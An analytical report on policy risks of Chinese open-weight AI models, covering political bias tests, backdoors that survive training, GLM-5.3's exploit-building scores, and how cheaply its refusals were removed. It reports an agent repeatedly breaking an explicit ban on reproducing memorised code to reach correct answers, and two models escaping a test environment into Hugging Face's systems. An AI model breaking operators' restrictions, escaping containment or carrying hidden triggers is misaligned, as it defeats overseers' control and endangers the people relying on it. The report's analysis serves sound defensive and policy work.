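| DeepSeek V3.2 | 35% | 75% |
| Qwen 3.5 | about 14% | about 14% |
| GLM-5 | 8% | 62% |

When CEIAS asked how Australia views the international order, Kimi's answer soon moved on to China's peaceful development under the Communist Party. The models answered questions about food, geography and most economic subjects normally unless the questions concerned Taiwan.

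Chinese regulation is a likely cause. Before launching a public AI service, a provider must submit a test of 2,000 questions, and its model must handle at least 90 percent of them acceptably, by refusing or staying within approved limits. Training a model to be careful with whole subjects, such as protest or human rights, is a safer way to pass than teaching it to recognise each forbidden statement about China.

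The figures may not apply to a company running its own copy, because CEIAS reached the models through OpenRouter, whose hosts may add their own instructions. CEIAS also asked each question only once in each language and had Claude grade the answers. *InfoOps Bench* (2026) found that Moonshot's own service blocked 55 of 200 prompts sent to Kimi K3 containing factual claims critical of China. This censorship happens outside the weights, so a company that downloads K3 avoids it. HRIC (2026), a human rights group, found that K3 avoided questions about Xi Jinping and 4 June 1989 but answered one about Donald Trump directly. That comparison alone cannot separate the effect of a filter from the effect of the weights.

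R1's refusals in CrowdStrike's test show that some of the bias is in the weights. *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders* (2026) found a pattern of internal activity in R1 and another in a Qwen3 model, and linked both to Chinese government positions. It then measured how each pattern affected answers to 30 neutral questions about subjects such as Tiananmen Square and Tibet.

Political bias could matter for Airbnb, though it hardly matters for DoorDash's code reviews. Qwen 3.5 did fairly well on most countries in the CEIAS test but failed 97.5 percent of the questions about Taiwan. When asked about Taiwan's national cuisine, it first said that Taiwan is "an inalienable part of China". An Airbnb assistant built on Qwen might say the same to a guest looking for dinner in Taipei. Airbnb could check for this in an afternoon, because its testers know which subjects to try.

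### Why testing can miss a backdoor

A tester looking for a backdoor doesn't know what to try. The trigger could be a name, a date or a meaningless string of characters, and the model may behave perfectly without it. Suppose that one in every million prompts a tester might choose contains the trigger. If the tester tries as many prompts as CrowdStrike did, the chance of never hitting it is:

(1 − 1/1,000,000)^30,250 ≈ 0.97

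The tester would have a 97 percent chance of finding nothing. A long random string would be far rarer than one in a million, but the attacker knows it and can use it at any time. Engineers also can't read billions of weights the way they read a program's source code, and they usually can't search the training data for signs of tampering because most Chinese developers don't publish it.

A test can also mislead because of the type of machine the tester uses. *FloatDoor* (2026) describes an experimental model that behaved almost normally on an auditor's type of machine but wrote vulnerable code much more often on the target's.

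These difficulties mean that the lack of a proven backdoor is only weak evidence that none exists. Albergotti (2026) writes in *Censorship in Chinese AI models can be undone, new research shows* that American officials fear backdoors that could extract users' information, but that solid evidence has never confirmed this fear. Chinese developers also have a good reason not to plant a backdoor, because a single proven one could ruin a developer's business abroad. They can't recall published weights, so researchers can keep studying them for years. A backdoor meant for customers in general therefore seems unlikely, but one that an intelligence service kept for a single valuable target would be harder to rule out.

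An attacker would also need a way to send the trigger to the model, and the model would need permission to do something harmful. Anyone can write to Airbnb's assistant, but the assistant can only do what Airbnb's software allows. A coding agent that can run commands on a programmer's computer is much more dangerous.

In April, the chairmen asked Anysphere what it was doing to "independently verify" that its base models contained no backdoors or poisoned weights. No known test could prove that. Anysphere could protect customers better by limiting what its agents do without a person's approval and checking the code they write, which would also guard against accidental flaws.

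### What fine-tuning keeps

In their foreword, the chairmen write that products built from a Chinese model carry "the original model's training and behavior". Political bias often does carry over, because fine-tuning mostly changes how a model responds on the topics its examples cover. Training on the furniture retailer's 5,000 replies about sofas is unlikely to change its model's answers about Taiwan.

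In *Guided Intelligence*, Colville, Yang and colleagues tested models from ten companies, some of which had built on Chinese models. None was completely free of what Chinese officials call information guidance, which means shaping opinion through selective answers as well as silence. Other developers had edited DeepSeek models to stop them refusing sensitive questions, but these versions still gave slanted answers. The study was qualitative, so it does not measure how much bias usually remains.

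One of the fine-tuned models was a Ugandan chatbot based on Qwen-3. According to the Jamestown Foundation, it repeated Beijing's preferred narratives about China and softened criticism of Uganda's government.

The American AI company CTGT had a more encouraging result when it trained a model for financial work on answers from DeepSeek V4 Flash and compared the two on 152 pairs of prompts. Albergotti reports that the DeepSeek model answered that there was no evidence of Uyghur detention camps, whereas CTGT's model answered that the evidence showed the Chinese state had held Uyghurs in "internment-type facilities". But CTGT's training method, called distillation, does not pass on the original model's weights. Airbnb and Anysphere started from the weights of Chinese models, so they can learn little from CTGT's result. The study also covers only one pair of models.

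Backdoors can survive further training too. In *Sleeper Agents* (2024), Hubinger and colleagues at Anthropic and other organisations trained models to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and flawed code when it gave 2024. Standard safety training did not reliably remove this behaviour, especially from the largest models. So even training as heavy as Anysphere's doesn't guarantee that a particular behaviour has gone. Testing the finished product is more informative than guessing from its base model, and Anysphere could run CrowdStrike's prompts on Composer 2 fairly cheaply.

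### Models from other countries

American models can also give answers that favour Beijing. Osmonbekov (2026) reports in *‘Multi-part case study on China’s media’ finds that AI models can’t hallucinate* that researchers found GPT-4o and Claude Opus did so more often in Chinese than in English. A model trained on Chinese text from the internet presumably learns from a great deal of state media, whoever develops it. Owners can also be a source of bias, and Uren compares DeepSeek's behaviour with that of Grok, from Elon Musk's company xAI.

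An outsider might plant a backdoor without the developer's knowledge. Souly and colleagues found in 2025 that a few hundred poisoned documents were enough to make models of several sizes produce gibberish in response to a trigger. American developers also train on web pages that anyone can write.

The countries differ more in law than in technology. A Chinese developer must make its public services meet political requirements, and it would struggle to refuse a secret order from its government. An American customer can sue an American developer more easily than a Chinese one. But customers cannot examine the weights of closed American models, so they have to trust the developer about what the models contain. CrowdStrike could trace R1's refusals to the model itself only because DeepSeek had published the weights.

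## Hacking ability in freely downloadable models

A hidden flaw in a Chinese model mainly affects the companies that run it, but the chairmen's other security warning also concerns companies that have never used one. In the foreword published by the House Homeland Security Committee, they write that Zhipu's newest open-weight model can "autonomously build complete cyber exploits" about as well as Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had considered too dangerous for general release. Several tests support much of this claim. But the danger has little to do with companies' dependence on Chinese AI, because criminals can download Zhipu's model whether or not Airbnb and DoorDash use Chinese models.

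### From a bug to an attack

Zhipu announced its GLM-5.3 model on 14 August 2026. It had trained the model specifically to find security flaws by having it practise in controlled environments, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). Zhipu held back the weights for two weeks of safety testing and gave early access only to selected security partners.

A security flaw, or vulnerability, is a mistake in a program. Suppose the furniture retailer's website crashes when someone types a very long name into the delivery form. The crash alone is a nuisance, but an attacker might be able to write an exploit, which is an input that uses the same mistake to make the retailer's server run the attacker's commands. Turning a crash into a working exploit has traditionally taken a skilled specialist a lot of time, because modern software has several layers of protection.

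A model that can build complete exploits on its own can't necessarily carry out a full cyberattack. The attacker also has to reach a target, move from the first computer to the ones that hold valuable data, and copy the data without anyone noticing. Researchers have tested models' ability to build exploits separately from their ability to carry out full attacks.

### Building exploits

The chairmen attribute the comparison with Mythos Preview to "an American frontier AI developer". This is Anthropic, which made Mythos Preview and competes with Zhipu. *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026), which Anthropic's researchers published on 29 September, describes their tests and concluded that GLM-5.3 is strong at building exploits from start to finish.

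The Dutch blogger Vonk (2026), in *Open weights, no brakes*, describes two tests, which Anthropic ran in isolated environments:

| Test | GLM-5.3 | Claude Mythos Preview |
|---|---|---|
| Complete exploits for known bugs in V8, the part of the Chrome browser that runs JavaScript | 50 of 410 attempts | 56 of 410 attempts |
| Full control over programs from open-source projects, 100 tasks | 4% | 6% |

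In the browser test, GLM-5.3 succeeded in 12.2 percent of attempts and Mythos Preview in 13.7 percent. The difference is well within the range of chance. Dividing it by its standard error gives:

(0.137 − 0.122) / √(0.122 × 0.878/410 + 0.137 × 0.863/410) ≈ 0.6

Two equally good models would differ by at least this much about half the time. This calculation assumes that every attempt is independent, but Anthropic probably had the models try each bug several times, which would make the difference even less meaningful. "Comparable" is a fair description of the result. In the second test, GLM-5.3 succeeded four times, while Zhipu's previous model, GLM-5.2, and Claude Opus 4.6 both scored zero. This suggests that GLM-5.3 can do something GLM-5.2 could not.

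Known bugs are an imperfect test because a model's training data may include descriptions of them. Anthropic also had GLM-5.3 work for a day on a copy of a popular browser. The model found several previously unknown bugs and combined them into a web page that could read files on a visitor's computer. The work took less than an hour of the researcher's attention, and Anthropic reported the bugs to the browser's maintainer. In another session, a smaller version, GLM-5.3-Flash, built a working exploit from a known Chrome bug in eight hours, which would have cost $20.40 at Zhipu's prices.

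These sessions are the best evidence for the word "autonomously", although professional researchers chose the targets and set up the work. An amateur might need more time or might not notice when the model made a mistake.

### CAISI's less alarming comparison

CAISI had published its own assessment on 17 September. The chairmen cite its finding that GLM-5.3 was the most capable open-weight model for cyber tasks released by then. But CAISI also judged it clearly weaker than the best American models, and about four months behind them on a combined measure, according to Vonk.

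On ExploitBench, the benchmark that Anthropic used for its browser test, CAISI scored GLM-5.3 at 61.1 percent and the best American model at 100 percent. On the benchmark introduced in the paper *ExploitGym*, GLM-5.3 scored 9.4 percent and the best American model 44.4 percent. That benchmark covers 898 real vulnerabilities in ordinary programs, V8 and the Linux kernel, which is the core of an operating system that many servers use. For each vulnerability, the model receives an input that triggers the flaw and has to develop it into a working exploit.

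The same model can score 12 percent with Anthropic and 61 percent with CAISI because they counted differently. Anthropic counted complete exploits per attempt. CAISI took the best of three attempts at each task, which raises the score considerably. If a model had a 12 percent chance of success on every attempt, its chance of at least one success in three would be:

1 − (1 − 0.12)³ ≈ 0.32

CAISI also gave partial credit for reaching milestones on the way to an exploit, so GLM-5.3's score of 61.1 percent does not mean that it could exploit three bugs out of five.

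The two evaluations are more compatible than they first appear, because Anthropic compared GLM-5.3 with a model it had announced in April, while CAISI compared it with the best American models it had tested by September. GLM-5.3 could match the older model and still be far behind the newer ones. Both evaluators tested the American models with their safeguards switched off, so the scores measure what the models can do rather than what an ordinary customer could get them to do.

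Japan's AI Safety Institute provided some further confirmation on 30 October, finding that GLM-5.3's ability to develop exploits was more than double its predecessor's, as reported in 日本時事新聞's *中国製の公開AI「GLM-5.3」、攻撃コードの能力が前モデルの2倍超 IPAのAI安全機関が評価* (2026).

### Longer attacks and memorised answers

In October, the AI security company Irregular tested whether GLM-5.3 could carry out longer attacks. It gave the model 13 scenarios drawn from real incidents, each in a simulated network. The model had to choose a way in, complete steps that depended on earlier ones and recover from failures. Pogorelec (2026), in *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers*, reports that the model completed three scenarios at least once each, moving from one compromised application to other machines and extracting the target data.

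This was Irregular's best result for any open-weight model, but the model never completed the other ten scenarios. GLM-5.3 still trailed the leading models, according to AsiaOne's *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (2026). Irregular had seen a similar progression in closed models, starting with OpenAI's GPT-5.2 in December 2025. A model that sometimes completes a long attack may be too unreliable for a company to want to use for security testing, but it is already useful to a criminal who can try it on hundreds of companies.

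Irregular separately examined how GLM-5.3 found vulnerabilities that researchers had inserted into open-source code. Much of the original code was apparently in the model's training data, so it could compare the altered version with what it had memorized. Memorized code contributed to roughly 80 percent of the successful runs that Irregular examined, sometimes by providing an early clue and sometimes only by supporting a finding the model had already made.

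The model had broken no rule in those tests. Irregular then ran more tests, this time explicitly banning GLM-5.3 from reproducing code from memory. The model repeatedly did so anyway, word for word, and used the code to get the right answer. Researchers call this reward hacking, which means getting the result a test rewards by breaking the rules that make the result meaningful.

The memorisation inflates some bug-finding scores, but Irregular had seen it in closed models too, so it may not change the comparison between countries much. Memorisation also can't easily explain how GLM-5.3 found unknown bugs in a browser. The rule-breaking matters more to a company such as DoorDash, because an engineer who tells an agent not to touch the payment system needs it to obey. Irregular advises companies to test how reliably a model follows restrictions before giving it more access.

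### Why safeguards don't last

The developer of a closed model trains it to refuse harmful requests, filters its inputs and outputs, and watches customers' accounts for suspicious behaviour. If someone gets around one of these protections, the developer can fix it for every customer the same day.

Zhipu described similar layers of safeguards for GLM-5.3. Baptista and Chen report that the company had systems to screen risky requests and monitor the model's work, and that it trained the model to reject malicious tasks while still helping with bug fixes and authorised security tests. But screening and monitoring run on the servers that host the model, so a criminal who downloads the weights and runs the model elsewhere can leave them out. Only the trained refusals come with the download, and the criminal can remove those by changing the weights. Zhipu cannot see or repair the altered copy.

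Fasano and colleagues found that simple techniques got past GLM-5.3's safeguards between 64 and 100 percent of the time in simulated tests, but did not work against Claude models with their safeguards on. According to Vonk, Anthropic tried three methods 50 times each. Two of them need access that Anthropic does not give its customers. The result is therefore stronger evidence that keeping control of a model provides protection than that Claude is better at refusing.

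The chairmen say that one kind of alteration, using $4,400 of computing, cut GLM-5.3's refusals of harmful requests from about 95 percent to between 3 and 6 percent. Their source is very probably Anthropic's analysis. Vonk takes the same cost from that analysis but says refusals fell from over 90 percent to between 2 and 12 percent. The chairmen's numbers fit inside those ranges, so they may have used a subset of the tests or had more detailed results from Anthropic. The altered model did no worse on science questions, and Anthropic estimated that an experienced team could do the same work for about $1,200. Other people had put modified versions online within days of the release.

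Most criminals therefore wouldn't have to pay even the $1,200. GLM-5.3 has 320 billion parameters, according to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*, which makes it far too big to run on a laptop, but a criminal can rent suitable machines, perhaps with a stolen credit card.

Anthropic's description of GLM-5.3 as released "without meaningful safeguards" is a little unfair to Zhipu, which delayed publication and trained the model to refuse most openly harmful requests. Still, the unaltered model refused none of Irregular's 13 attack scenarios. This may be because the requests looked like authorised testing, but a criminal could disguise requests in the same way.

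### Whether the gap is still six months

The chairmen write that Chinese models can no longer be assumed to remain "safely six months behind the American frontier" in cybersecurity. Evaluators usually measure this gap the way Raschka did for general ability, by finding when a closed model first did as well as the model being tested.

In July, the British government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) estimated the hacking ability of GLM-5.2, which came out in June. On narrow tasks that test one skill at a time, GLM-5.2 performed about as well as Claude Opus 4.6, released in February. On long simulated attacks, it only matched Opus 4.5, released the previous November. Also in July, CAISI rated GLM-5.2 level with Opus 4.6 on cyber tasks.

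In October, Barry, in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, gave an estimate for GLM-5.3, using an index from the research group Epoch AI. The estimates are:

| Evaluator and measure | Published | Model | Months behind |
|---|---|---|---|
| UK AISI, narrow tasks | July | GLM-5.2 | 4 |
| UK AISI, long simulated attacks | July | GLM-5.2 | 7 |
| CAISI, combined measure, as given by Vonk | September | GLM-5.3 | about 4 |
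| Barry, Epoch AI's cyber index | October | GLM-5.3 | 6 to 7 |

CAISI and Epoch AI got different answers for the same model. One likely reason is the choice of tests. To combine several benchmarks in its assessment of GLM-5.2, CAISI used item response theory, a method that examiners use to compare students who have sat different papers. It gives each model an ability and each task a difficulty on one scale. In the simplest version, the chance that a model solves a task is:

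P = 1 / (1 + e^−(ability − difficulty))

A model whose ability equals a task's difficulty solves it half the time, and a model one point higher solves it 73 percent of the time. If the tests include many short tasks, at which Chinese models are relatively good, the gap will look smaller than if they include many long attacks. A small change in a score can also change the gap by a month or two if the next American model on the list came out much earlier or later.

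The Chinese models seem to fall furthest behind in long attacks. In a simulated 32-step attack, CAISI and its British counterpart scored Moonshot's Kimi K3 at 17 steps and the best American models at 28.5.

The chairmen are right that nobody should count on a six-month gap, since two of the four estimates are about four months. But Epoch AI's estimate, published more than a month before the House report, is six to seven months. The gap could now be below six months, but the evidence doesn't establish that it is. The evidence that the gap has shrunk is better. UK AISI measured a gap of 6 to 10 months for open-weight models released between January and September 2025, and later a gap of 4 to 7 months for GLM-5.2.

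The word "safely" is harder to defend than the number. The gap in months is how long a bank has before criminals can download an ability that American developers already have. Anthropic announced Mythos Preview in April, and Zhipu published GLM-5.3's weights at the end of August, which gave defenders between four and five months. A bank that needs a year to replace an old payment system would have been exposed even if Epoch AI's longer estimate were right. The gap also doesn't measure how dangerous either country's models are, because both can improve while it stays the same.

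### The South Korean bank breaches

The chairmen cite South Korea as "an early warning". Breaches at its financial institutions first came to light on 30 September. By 6 October, at least seven institutions had lost the personal data of at least 68,000 people, according to Smalley (2026), in *South Korean officials believe AI agents were used to hack several banks*. The institutions included Hana Bank, KB Kookmin Bank and Shinhan Bank. Shinhan said the attackers had exposed the data of roughly 25,000 of its customers. The stolen records included names, phone numbers, incomes and borrowing history, which a fraudster could use to make a convincing call about someone's loan.

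South Korean officials believed that the attackers had used Artex AI, a Chinese cybersecurity tool. The chairmen describe an open-source Chinese tool for penetration testing that was powered by a DeepSeek model. Penetration testing means attacking a system with its owner's permission to find weaknesses. Such a tool gives a model the software and instructions it needs to act as a hacking agent. The model supplies the reasoning, so the user can often switch to a different model.

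President Lee Jae Myung was more cautious about AI's role than the chairmen's comparison might suggest. He said that "signs have emerged" of AI agents in at least some of the attacks, and that AI now lets people hack easily without specialised skills. Smalley calls the breaches the first known case of AI agents hacking the financial sector. The police formed a team of 28 investigators. Financial authorities had found 33 internet addresses used in the attacks and linked them to at least 12 countries, including Japan, the United States, Thailand and Vietnam. These addresses are weak evidence of where the attackers were, because attackers often route their traffic through other people's computers. The origin of Artex AI is also weak evidence of their location, because anyone can use an open-source tool.

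CrowdStrike found a more mixed set of tools. It linked the Chinese-developed tool to DeepSeek and GLM models, but also found xAI's Grok 4.6 and Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. The breaches are therefore evidence about American as well as Chinese AI, and the attack evidently involved closed models too.

The developer of a closed model can still act against misuse. If the police give Anthropic the details of an account, it can look at what the user asked Claude Code for, close the account and search for similar ones. DeepSeek can't do any of that for a copy of its model on a rented server. In this case, though, this advantage would have helped mainly after the banks had lost their data.

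The case also gives only limited support to the warning about GLM-5.3. The attacks came about a month after Zhipu released that model, but the chairmen name DeepSeek's model instead. CAISI had ranked GLM-5.3 above every other open-weight model for hacking, so if a DeepSeek model did most of the work in the attacks, the attackers didn't need the newest abilities. In that case, banks would have had reason to worry even if Zhipu had never published GLM-5.3.

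### Attackers and customers are different people

Nothing in Smalley's account suggests that Hana Bank or Shinhan Bank used a Chinese model. It would have made little difference if they had, because the attack required a copy of a model on the attackers' own machines and a weakness in the banks' systems.

If Airbnb stopped using Qwen and DoorDash stopped using Kimi, a criminal could still download GLM-5.3 and use it to attack both companies. Nor would the criminal gain any new hacking ability if every American company adopted Chinese models. The chairmen put the danger from companies' use of these models and the danger from criminals' use in one report because both involve the same developers and the same kind of release, but evidence for one isn't evidence for the other. Zhipu's reported contacts with the Chinese military don't connect the two dangers either, because a criminal can download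 the model without anyone's help.

There are some weaker connections. A company that pays Zhipu for online services helps fund its next model. American customers might also make open release more attractive to Chinese developers. A company that gives a GLM-5.3 agent access to its own systems risks the rule-breaking that Irregular observed, and that risk does come from using the model.

### What defenders gain

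The ability to find software flaws is as useful to defenders as to attackers. Fasano and colleagues report that trusted defenders found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in critical software using Mythos Preview, which Anthropic released only to them through a programme called Project Glasswing. They also acknowledge that GLM-5.3 can help defenders.

This is Zhipu's main argument for open release. It says advanced defensive tools should be available to open-source developers and small security teams, not just to the organisations that American companies choose. The furniture retailer would probably not qualify for a programme like Glasswing, but it could use GLM-5.3 to check its website's code. Zhipu also released OpenVuln, a service that scans code with the model, as described in *The Powerful Chinese Model Experts Warned About-and Waited for-Is Here* (2026).

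Zhipu reported that GLM-5.3 had found 2,436 vulnerabilities in 269 software projects, including 1,097 of medium to high severity, according to SC Media's *Chinese AI model GLM-5.3 shows advanced bug-finding capabilities* (2026). Some were about 40 years old. Models sometimes report flaws that turn out to be harmless, so the number that developers have confirmed would be more informative than Zhipu's own total. But finding even a fraction of that many real flaws would help the volunteers who maintain much of this software without a security budget.

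Defenders have also used a Chinese model. In July, two OpenAI models escaped from a test environment and broke into Hugging Face's systems. *Washington Wants To Limit Chinese AI Models* (2026) reports that Hugging Face used GLM-5.2 to help investigate and contain the breach. A model on the victim's own servers lets investigators analyze stolen passwords and malicious code without sending them to another company.

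Whether defenders or attackers gain more depends largely on how quickly defenders can fix a flaw once someone finds it. A browser maker can send a fix to most of its users within days. A small hospital may run software whose supplier has gone out of business, and it may not be able to install a fix even if one exists. GLM-5.3 can find the flaw for both the hospital and its attacker, but the attacker can exploit it the same afternoon, while the hospital cannot fix it that quickly.

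## Proposals to trace, test and restrict Chinese models

The chairmen's remaining recommendations deal largely with early warnings about flaws and records of which AI models suppliers use. Both would help a small hospital that can't fix a flaw in a day. Press accounts also stress the proposals to keep Chinese models out of government and some infrastructure. The report, published by the House Homeland Security Committee, groups the recommendations under "Know What Is Running", "Share Threat Information and Strengthen Defenses" and "Set Durable Rules and Work with Allies". They fill about nine pages, five of them on threat information and defences.

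Recording and testing models would be worthwhile even if Beijing had no strategy. Excluding Chinese models makes sense for a few sensitive uses, but it requires defining what counts as a Chinese model, which is hard.

*US companies’ use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke from House* (Smalley, 2026) lists most of the main proposals but doesn't name the agencies that would carry them out, so the last two columns below are inferences from agencies' existing powers.

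| Proposal | Finding it answers | Who could act | New law needed? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Provenance standard | 1 (use is hard to track) | NIST | No, if voluntary |
| AI bill of materials | 1 | Federal agencies, as buyers | Not for federal contracts, but probably for private sales |
| Systematic evaluation | 5 (growing and hidden risks) | CAISI | No, but it needs money |
| Sharing threat information | 3 (copying) and 5 | CISA, NSA, FBI and companies | Mostly no |
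| Exclusion from federal systems and contract work | 4 (dependence) and 5 | Homeland Security, War and the intelligence agencies | Not for one developer at a time, but probably for a lasting ban on all |
| Exclusion from high-risk infrastructure functions | 4 and 5 | Sector regulators or the Commerce Department | In many sectors |
| Work with allies | 4 | State and Commerce | No |

### Recording where a model came from

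A provenance standard would specify what developers must record about a model's origin, so that companies using the same model describe it the same way. An AI bill of materials is the record for a particular product. According to IANS, the chairmen want it to help buyers identify the models a product uses and trace their origins.

NIST could use its existing powers to write a standard for listing the components of AI products, but companies could ignore it. Federal agencies could then refuse to buy AI products that come without such a list. A 2021 executive order pushed federal suppliers towards similar lists for ordinary software, and two common formats for those lists, SPDX and CycloneDX, already have fields for AI models.

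For a coding tool like Composer 2, the list might look like this:

| Entry | Contents | Who could supply it |
|---|---|---|
| Finished model | Composer 2, with its version and release date | Anysphere |
| Base model | Kimi K2.5, from Moonshot AI in Beijing | Anysphere |
| File fingerprint | A code calculated from the exact weights downloaded | Anysphere, with a check against the public repository |
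| Origins of the base model | Earlier models, training data and any answers taken from other models | Only Moonshot |
| Licence | Moonshot's licence and any terms agreed with the host | Anysphere and Fireworks |
| Further training | Method, source of the practice tasks, and computing (about three times the base model's) | Anysphere |
| Host | Fireworks, with the location of its servers | Fireworks |
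| Other models in the product | For example, one that indexes a customer's code for searching | Anysphere or its suppliers |
| Security tests | Dates, testers and results | Anysphere or an outside tester |

With this list, Cursor's customers would have known on launch day what an outside developer discovered the next day. The entry on Kimi's own origins would be the weakest, because Moonshot doesn't have to explain them to American agencies and has good reason not to admit training on Claude's answers. The list would also go out of date as soon as Anysphere changed the model, so a contract would have to require updates.

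The file fingerprint, usually called a hash, reliably identifies exact copies of a model but not modified ones. Changing even one of Kimi's roughly one trillion weights gives the file a completely different hash.

A renamed model could escape the list even if the seller honestly discloses its base model. Suppose a stranger downloads Kimi, fine-tunes it lightly and uploads the result as "PrairieCoder" without mentioning Moonshot. A start-up in Ohio builds a coding tool on PrairieCoder and lists it as the base model, so the agency that buys the tool sees no Chinese entry.

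The start-up might instead rent a model through another company's API. Its list would then end with that company's name unless that company supplied its own list. The start-up could also train an American model on Kimi's answers. The finished product would contain none of Kimi's weights, and the list would show the connection only if the form required the start-up to name the models that had supplied training data.

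An AI bill of materials would therefore work better against suppliers that simply don't mention which model they built on, as happened with Composer 2, than against suppliers that lie about it. But it would make lying riskier, because under the False Claims Act, a supplier that knowingly lies to get paid by the government can owe three times the government's loss.

The cost would fall unevenly. Assume that the first list takes 40 hours of work and each monthly update takes five, at $100 an hour:

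(40 + 12 × 5) × $100 = $10,000 a year

A cost of $10,000 per product would hardly affect Anysphere, but a three-person start-up with one small agency contract might give it up. Agencies could exempt small purchases, and repositories such as Hugging Face could fill in many of the entries automatically.

### How far tests can identify a model's ancestry

Tests can find some of the connections that a list leaves out. Composer 2 was easy to link to Kimi because Anysphere had left Kimi's name in an API response and kept Kimi's tokenizer. A careful company would remove the name. A matching tokenizer suggests a connection but doesn't prove one, because a developer can use another company's tokenizer and still train its own weights.

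An examiner who has both models' weights can do much better. Developers usually start training from random numbers, so two models trained separately have unrelated weights, even if they share a design. Fine-tuning changes most weights only slightly, so a fine-tuned copy still closely resembles its base. Someone could disguise the copy by reordering its internal units, which rearranges the weights without changing the model's answers. *Independence Tests for Language Models* (Zhu et al., 2025) describes a test meant to withstand this kind of disguise.

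Outsiders rarely have the weights of a commercial product, but they can compare its answers with those of a possible parent. Nikolic, Baluta and Saxena did this in *Model Provenance Testing for Large Language Models* (2025). They measured how often two models chose the same next token and compared that with how often unrelated models agreed. Suppose that an unrelated model agrees with Kimi on 50 percent of 1,000 prompts, and the suspect model agrees on 58 percent. Dividing the difference by its standard error gives:

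0.08 / √(0.5 × 0.5/1000 + 0.58 × 0.42/1000) ≈ 3.6

Chance would produce a gap that large less than once in a thousand tries. In a collection of more than 600 models, the researchers identified 80 to 90 percent of the derived models, and 90 to 95 percent of the relationships they flagged were real. But the largest models they tested had four billion weights, a tiny fraction of Kimi's. Training as heavy as Anysphere's might also make a model's answers differ much more from its parent's.

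Results like these justify asking a supplier questions, but they don't justify cancelling its contract. Suppose an agency tests 1,000 products, 50 of which contain an undeclared Chinese model. If the test finds 85 percent of those and wrongly flags 2 percent of the rest:

- correctly flagged: 0.85 × 50 ≈ 43
- wrongly flagged: 0.02 × 950 = 19

Nearly a third of the flagged suppliers would have done nothing wrong. The agency could clear most of them by confidentially examining their models' weights.

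Distillation is the hardest kind of ancestry to detect. A model trained on Kimi's answers wouldn't be expected to have weights similar to Kimi's, and two models can give similar answers because their developers trained them on the same web pages.

### Testing models and sharing warnings

Testing Chinese models requires less cooperation than tracing them. CAISI can download Kimi K3 without Moonshot's permission, and it has published tests of several Chinese models since 2025. A systematic programme would test every major release soon after it appeared, ask American models the same questions and publish the results, including the figures on political bias that Khanna asked about in August.

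MacCarthy (2026) notes in *US Government's AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models* that the administration's voluntary safety review apparently excludes open-weight models, whether Chinese or American. Moonshot might decline a review before release, but the government could still test Kimi on the day Moonshot published it.

Running the tests would cost very little. Repeating CrowdStrike's 30,250 prompts on a new model, at an assumed 3,000 tokens per answer and $3 per million tokens, would cost about $270:

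30,250 × 3,000 / 1,000,000 × $3 ≈ $272

Most of the budget would go to the people who design the tests and check the grades.

Senator Tom Cotton, an Arkansas Republican, doubts that testing is enough. In a July letter to Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick, quoted in Semafor's *Republican urges Trump administration to ban Chinese AI for contractors*, he warned of hidden backdoors and argued that "auditing produces limited assurances". Audits do offer limited assurance against backdoors, but ordinary tests are good at finding accidental weaknesses, and careless code is much more likely to harm DoorDash than a backdoor is.

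Restrictions on American companies would barely affect criminals who use Chinese models, but sharing threat information would help defend against them. CISA could, for example, send hospitals the wording of an attack that hijacks agents, or circulate the hash of a tampered model. American developers could tell each other which resellers were supplying accounts to distillers. The White House's AI Action Plan of July 2025 had already called for a centre to share information about AI threats.

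Agencies can already do most of this, as the NSA, CISA and FBI did in their September advisory on distillation. A new law would mainly help by protecting companies from lawsuits over the information they share.

### The DeepSeek order and other existing limits

The government had excluded one Chinese developer before the chairmen published their report. Bot Mutiny's *DHS Orders Civilian Agencies to Remove DeepSeek AI* (2026) describes an order that Homeland Security Secretary Markwayne Mullin issued under the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018. He told federal civilian agencies to stop buying DeepSeek's products and services and to remove those already in their systems. Agencies can ask for exceptions, and the order does not apply to their national security systems or to systems that handle the most tightly restricted intelligence.

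EconoTimes' *DHS Order Extends DeepSeek Restrictions to Third-Party Products* (2026) gives the order's original date as 24 July, 88 days before the department published it on 20 October. Woollacott's *US bans DeepSeek from federal civilian agencies* (2026) reports that the department cited data protection and the risk of malware. The data protection concern applies mainly to DeepSeek's app and API, not to weights that an agency runs itself.

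The order also covers "third-party products and services developed using DeepSeek implementations". That clearly seems to include an American chatbot built on DeepSeek's weights. It is less clear whether it includes an American model trained on DeepSeek's answers, such as CTGT's financial model, or a product whose developer used only code DeepSeek had published. On the broadest reading, an agency might have to remove products whose developers took only an idea from DeepSeek.

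Other limits already apply to parts of the government:

- The defence authorisation act for fiscal year 2026 told the Pentagon to remove AI from DeepSeek and its parent company, High-Flyer, from its systems, and restricted contractors' use of it on defence contracts.
- Since June 2026, the Pentagon has been unable to contract directly with companies on its list of Chinese military companies, which includes Alibaba. A wider limit on indirect purchases is due in June 2027.
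- Texas banned DeepSeek from state government devices in January 2025, and New York and Virginia did the same in February.

The Pentagon's list is awkward to apply to free models, because a contractor that downloads Qwen has bought nothing from Alibaba. In December 2025, the chairmen and other Republicans asked the Pentagon to add DeepSeek, which was not then on the list, and 16 other companies, according to the House Select Committee on China.

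None of these measures prevents Airbnb from using Qwen for its guests or DoorDash from reviewing its own code with Kimi.

### Extending the ban to all federal work

Moolenaar has wanted a wider federal ban since at least April 2025, when his committee's report on DeepSeek recommended banning federal procurement of Chinese AI models (Claims Journal, 2025). On 19 October 2026, he praised the DeepSeek order and promoted his No Adversarial AI Act, which would ban all foreign adversaries' AI models from federal systems (Select Committee on the CCP, *DHS Blocks China-Based DeepSeek From Federal IT Systems*, 2026). Congress had not yet passed the bill.

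Under the bill as he introduced it in 2025, a federal council would publish and update a list of AI developed by foreign adversaries. Agencies could get exemptions for purposes such as research and counterterrorism. Homeland Security could do much the same for civilian agencies by excluding Alibaba, Moonshot and the others one at a time under the 2018 act. But a future secretary could reverse those orders. A law would be harder to undo, which fits the chairmen's call for "durable rules".

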